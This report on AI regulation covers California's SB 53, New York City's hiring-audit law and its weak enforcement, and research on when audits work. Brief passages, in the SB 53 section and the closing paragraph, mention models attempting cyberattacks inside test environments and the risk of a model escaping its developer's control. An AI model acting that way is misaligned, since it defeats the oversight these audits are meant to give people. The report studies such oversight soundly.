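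The federal government has relied on a White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and NPR notes that it is nonbinding. As under SB 53, companies commit to managing their own risks, but the accord has no penalties. A company that falsely told customers it was honouring the accord might still face a claim for deception under state law.

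### Too much paper and too little force

SB 53 probably creates only modest extra work for the largest developers, although critics who think it requires too much paperwork can point to the ten-part framework, the annual review, the reports for each model and the regular summaries of internal risk. The legislature found that the major companies had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them put the required information in the system cards they already publish. Similar laws in several states will add to the work if each has its own forms and deadlines.

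OpenAI's two frameworks are a better example of the problem. If the company's account is right, its staff make safety decisions under one document and use another to explain those decisions to regulators. The company then has to keep the two consistent, and Midas found what looks like a mismatch within weeks. A second document can be useful if it describes internal practice in terms outsiders understand, but it is paper compliance if nobody uses its risk levels to make decisions. In that case, requiring more detail would make the document longer without changing those decisions.

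A more serious complaint, reported by SlashGear, is that SB 53 lost much of the 2024 bill's regulatory force. The penalties support this view. A $1m fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20bn a year. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity or a delayed launch might cost far more, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about when to release a model.

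Higher penalties alone could lead companies to make vaguer promises. California could discourage this by setting a few minimum commitments, such as testing the isolation of any environment in which a model attempts cyberattacks. It could also require a short table with each release that lists every safeguard in the framework, whether it applied to the model, and why. This would take little extra work if the company had followed its framework, and it would have forced OpenAI to say plainly whether it had assessed Astra for loss of control.

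## New York City's hiring-audit law and what makes audits work

Unlike California's SB 53, which covers a different kind of AI, New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to choose between job applicants have had to have an outsider test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. Few employers have published one, and the city has done little to find out why. Research on audits in other fields helps explain this and shows what has made those audits work better.

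### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give a candidate a score, ranking or recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test only if the employer does one of three things:

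- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

Suppose two firms buy the same program to score CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision, and the interview and references 30% each. The other gives the score and the interview 35% each and the references 30%. The law covers the first firm's use of the program. It probably doesn't cover the second's, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, and an applicant has no way to tell the two firms apart.

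Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* adds that the law applies to hiring and promotion, but not to pay or dismissal. The law also doesn't cover software that searches for people who haven't yet applied. It covers only jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to such an office.

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and include instructions for requesting another method of assessment, though the employer can usually refuse.

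Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so an employer can't easily work out what it might owe. A single violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The auditor first calculates a selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then divides it by the rate for the most-selected group:

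impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate.

If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.24. The impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6, so women are 60% as likely as men to move forward. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and a reason to look further. In the example, the tool would have to select 32 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer has to publish the 0.6 but can keep using the tool. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results, although other laws against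 discrimination still apply.

Some tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cutoff. For example, if half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, and 8% of men but 2% of women score that high, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25.

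The ratio also doesn't show how well the tool finds suitable people. A program that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

A few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports what they found:

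| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that met the law as the researchers understood it. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell students, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

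These figures don't prove that any particular employer broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or may have correctly decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one. It may also never have heard of the law, be using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or have an audit it doesn't want to publish. Some employers may have posted their documents where the students didn't find them, and employers can email notices instead of posting them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

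Consumer Reports, a consumer group, wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants is unclear, because no law requires employers to measure the bias of human recruiters.

Employers with poor results have a good reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 can serve as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, while a missing audit risks only a fine, and only if the city notices. With a hypothetical 1% chance of being fined each year, even the $547,500 maximum would mean an expected cost of about $5,500. The pressure to withhold results seems to be real. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.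 Wright and colleagues describe one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they don't know why.

By September 2024, a public tracker had found audits from 25 companies, two of which had since removed them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that the law "has no teeth" (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

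### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and reading 116 audits in 44 reports for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), the most thorough study of the documents themselves. The city keeps no central collection, and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that still uses the tool needs a new audit every year.

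More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell study were that low. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios. The Cornell study had 13 different reports with about 30 ratios each, so if its nine low ratios were scattered at random, about half the reports would contain at least one. The later study also covers more audits and divides them up differently, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

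Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If *a* people in a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

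*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

The lower figure holds if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper figure holds if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them. Suppose the example above also includes 20 applicants whose sex the employer doesn't know. The rate for women could then be as low as 24/120 (0.20) or as high as 44/120 (about 0.37). With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.92, so the employer can't tell whether the tool is above or below the four-fifths line.

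Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits contained almost no information about real hiring. The rules allow invented or borrowed "test data" when an employer doesn't have enough of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an audit on one firm's website might include few or none of that firm's own applicants. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the background of most applicants.

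A few of these faults violated the law. For example, 86% of the audits omitted the date when the employer first used the tool. But an employer could follow every rule and still publish an audit from which readers learn very little.

### The Comptroller's test calls

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The state auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and repeated a check the department had made of 32 companies.

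| What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Complaints | Very few in two years |
| Test calls about hiring tools | 75% never reached the department |
| The department's own check of 32 companies | It had found one problem |
| The auditors' check of the same companies | At least 17 potential violations |

RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates, reports two complaints. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, let alone whether the law covers that software. Those who did suspect a violation had trouble reporting it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say that the helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

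The gap between one problem and 17 may be smaller than it looks, because the 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated, and one company may account for several. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so the sample leaves out every employer that had published nothing, a group that will include most of the worst offenders.

According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the law. The law therefore can't be the only reason for the department's weak results. Wright and colleagues had written that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

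In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak evidence that employers comply, because the department relies on complaints instead of looking for violations itself, a practice it blamed on limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

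Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more consistent if the department keeps its promises. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced 20% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

### A new commissioner

The department has changed since it made those promises. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns businesses to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. These additions partly address the complaint about resources.

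The department also published a policy statement in the autumn that warned firms against harmful uses of algorithms. In October, it proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

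It isn't yet clear how much of this effort will go to hiring software. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces, but the largest case it describes is a $131.5m settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. The settlement requires DoorDash to support a system through which workers send details of their trips directly to the department, whose analysts can then look for underpayment. Job applicants could similarly report which employers rejected them, although they would know much less than couriers do about what happened.

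In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, which reduced one of the legal risks of having a low impact ratio. But that December, New York State added the right to bring such cases to its human rights law. State courts had largely accepted them already, but a clear statute may encourage more lawsuits, and it gives employers another reason not to publish a low ratio.

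Connecticut based part of its new law on New York City's but left out the audits. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell people when a tool is a substantial factor in a decision about them. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. Testing could therefore help an employer in Connecticut, whereas in New York City publishing the result mostly creates a risk.

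The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees.

### Why rules turn into paper

Local Law 144 looks like a case of paper compliance. Long before the city passed the law, scholars had described how this happens in other fields.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after audits had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that it is difficult and expensive to judge whether a hospital treats patients well, so auditors tend to check its management systems instead, because these leave records. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. Sometimes a separate office does this and the rest of the organisation carries on as before. In other cases, staff reorganise their work around whatever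 the auditor counts, which can be worse. A bias audit based on random scores is an extreme example of the first case, since it meets a demand for numbers without changing how anyone hires.

American civil rights statutes banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do to comply. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how employers responded by creating visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Only some of these changed how managers treated people. Judges increasingly accepted the existence of these structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped set the standard by which courts judged them.

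Edelman's account fits the way employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers their software. It also points to a risk in Connecticut's approach. If courts there give employers credit for testing without asking who was missing from the data, a weak test will help employers in court nearly as much as a good one and take much less work.

Andrew Rae and David Provan, who study safety at work, make a related distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). They define safety work as activity meant to manage safety, such as risk assessments, meetings and audits. The safety of work is whether people get hurt. Safety work can continue for years without making operations safer because it reassures managers, satisfies customers and regulators, and shows that the organisation cares. Managers are also reluctant to stop it, since serious accidents are rare and nobody can be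 sure that the safety work wasn't preventing one.

The effect of audits should be easier to measure in hiring than for frontier models, because nobody can count catastrophes caused by those models the way a regulator can count rejected applicants. An employer that rejects 5,000 people a year produces plenty of outcomes, so a regulator could find out fairly quickly whether audited employers treat applicants more equally than others do.

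Power and Edelman explain how paper compliance develops, but they don't show that every audit or planning rule leads to it. Two studies of pollution rules are better evidence on whether such rules work in practice, because they measured the factories' pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the usual system, a factory chose and paid its auditor, who could expect to lose the customer by reporting a violation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. Over two years, they made four changes:

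- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat the measurements at a random sample of factories.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors had made them up.

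The changes made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the large differences between factories, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

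The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get much less of the benefit.

It also mattered that the regulator could use the reports, because it had a legal limit to compare them with and could order a factory to close. In a second experiment with the same regulator, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues arranged extra inspections for a random group of factories. These factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the standards. But the regulator did not impose costly penalties any more often than before, and average pollution did not fall significantly. The programme was still a success by the usual administrative measures, which is a good reason to distrust counts of audits and inspections as evidence that a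 rule works.

### Plans for using fewer toxic chemicals

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) is about a less strict kind of rule, closer to California's safety frameworks than to New York's audits. Fourteen US states had required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it. In general, the factories set their own goals and the law didn't force them to achieve the planned reductions, so a factory could write a plan and then ignore it.

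Bennear compared factories in these states with others across the country, using data on more than 31,000 plants. The planning rules were associated with a fall of about 30% in toxic releases, and factories covered by them were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years, plausibly because planning made managers look for savings they had overlooked, and they found the easy ones early.

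This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the rules at random, so states that adopted them may have differed in other ways. Bennear's method allowed for many of those differences. Factories also reported their own releases and didn't have to report quantities below a threshold, so some of the apparent reduction could come from plants that dropped out of the records.

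Even so, a 30% fall is hard to dismiss as paperwork. Factories had a reason to act on their plans because buying and disposing of chemicals costs money. Employers have more mixed incentives. They might benefit from learning that their software rejects good candidates, but an audit might also produce evidence that a claimant's lawyer could use. They also usually can't fix the software themselves because a vendor owns it. A planning rule would probably work better if it applied to the vendor, which can fix the tool for all its customers at once. New York City chose to regulate employers partly because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction.

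### Which conditions AI audits could meet

The Gujarat reforms suggest a list of conditions against which to test an AI audit. Local Law 144 meets few of them.

| Condition | Gujarat experiment | Local Law 144 | Could AI audits meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited firm doesn't choose the auditor | Random assignment | The employer chooses | Yes for hiring tools, but few outsiders can test frontier models |
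| The auditor's pay doesn't depend on the result | Fixed fee from a common fund | The employer pays | Yes, if firms pay into a fund |
| Somebody rechecks a sample | A second team repeated the measurements | No routine recheck | Yes, if firms keep the data and the version tested |
| There is a standard to measure against | Legal limits on pollution | A ratio with no pass mark | Partly for hiring, but not yet for loss of control |
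| Bad results have consequences | The regulator could close a factory | None for a low ratio | Only if a law provides for them |

The city could adopt the conditions about choosing and paying auditors for hiring tools without new technology. It could charge employers a fee and assign each one an auditor from an approved list. Gerchick and colleagues found 11 auditors at work, which is enough to start, though the three busiest produced 56% of the reports.

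Rechecking a hiring audit could be easier than rechecking was in Gujarat, where the second team had to return soon and hope that conditions hadn't changed, because smoke blows away. Another auditor could recalculate every ratio months later from the same file of applicants and scores, but the obstacle is getting access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A recheck can expose a dishonest calculation only if the second auditor sees the original records, including those of applicants the first auditor left out.

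A strict pass mark of 0.8 for the impact ratio would penalize many small employers for chance results. If 50 men and 50 women apply, and each has a 20% chance of selection, luck alone will put the ratio below 0.8 more than half the time. A strict pass mark would also encourage other employers to choose whichever data put them at 0.81, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just under the pollution limit. A better rule would require an employer with a low ratio and enough applicants to investigate the cause, and either fix the tool or show that it predicts job performance. The random rechecks would then matter more than they do now, because employers would have more to gain from reporting a favorable ratio.

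Better auditors would not help with employers that never commission an audit. At present, an employer that publishes nothing has made no claim that anyone can check. The city could end most of this null compliance by requiring every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses software to score applicants, which product it uses, and how much weight it gives the score. The department's new analysts could compare the statements with vendors' customer lists, and a false statement would be evidence of a violation.

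The conditions would be harder to meet in audits of frontier models, such as those Illinois will require. Random assignment works only if several qualified auditors exist and developers will trust any of them with confidential systems. METR's six staff at Anthropic are there by agreement with the company. A common fund would be easier to arrange, because a handful of rich developers could readily afford it.

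The usefulness of a recheck depends on what the auditor is asked to establish. Two teams can look at the records and agree on whether a developer verified that its test environment was isolated or applied the safeguards in its framework, so a second auditor would catch a false report on either. But there is no accepted way to measure whether a model is likely to escape its developer's control. Auditors have to use their judgement, so two honest auditors could disagree, and a recheck would not show which was wrong.
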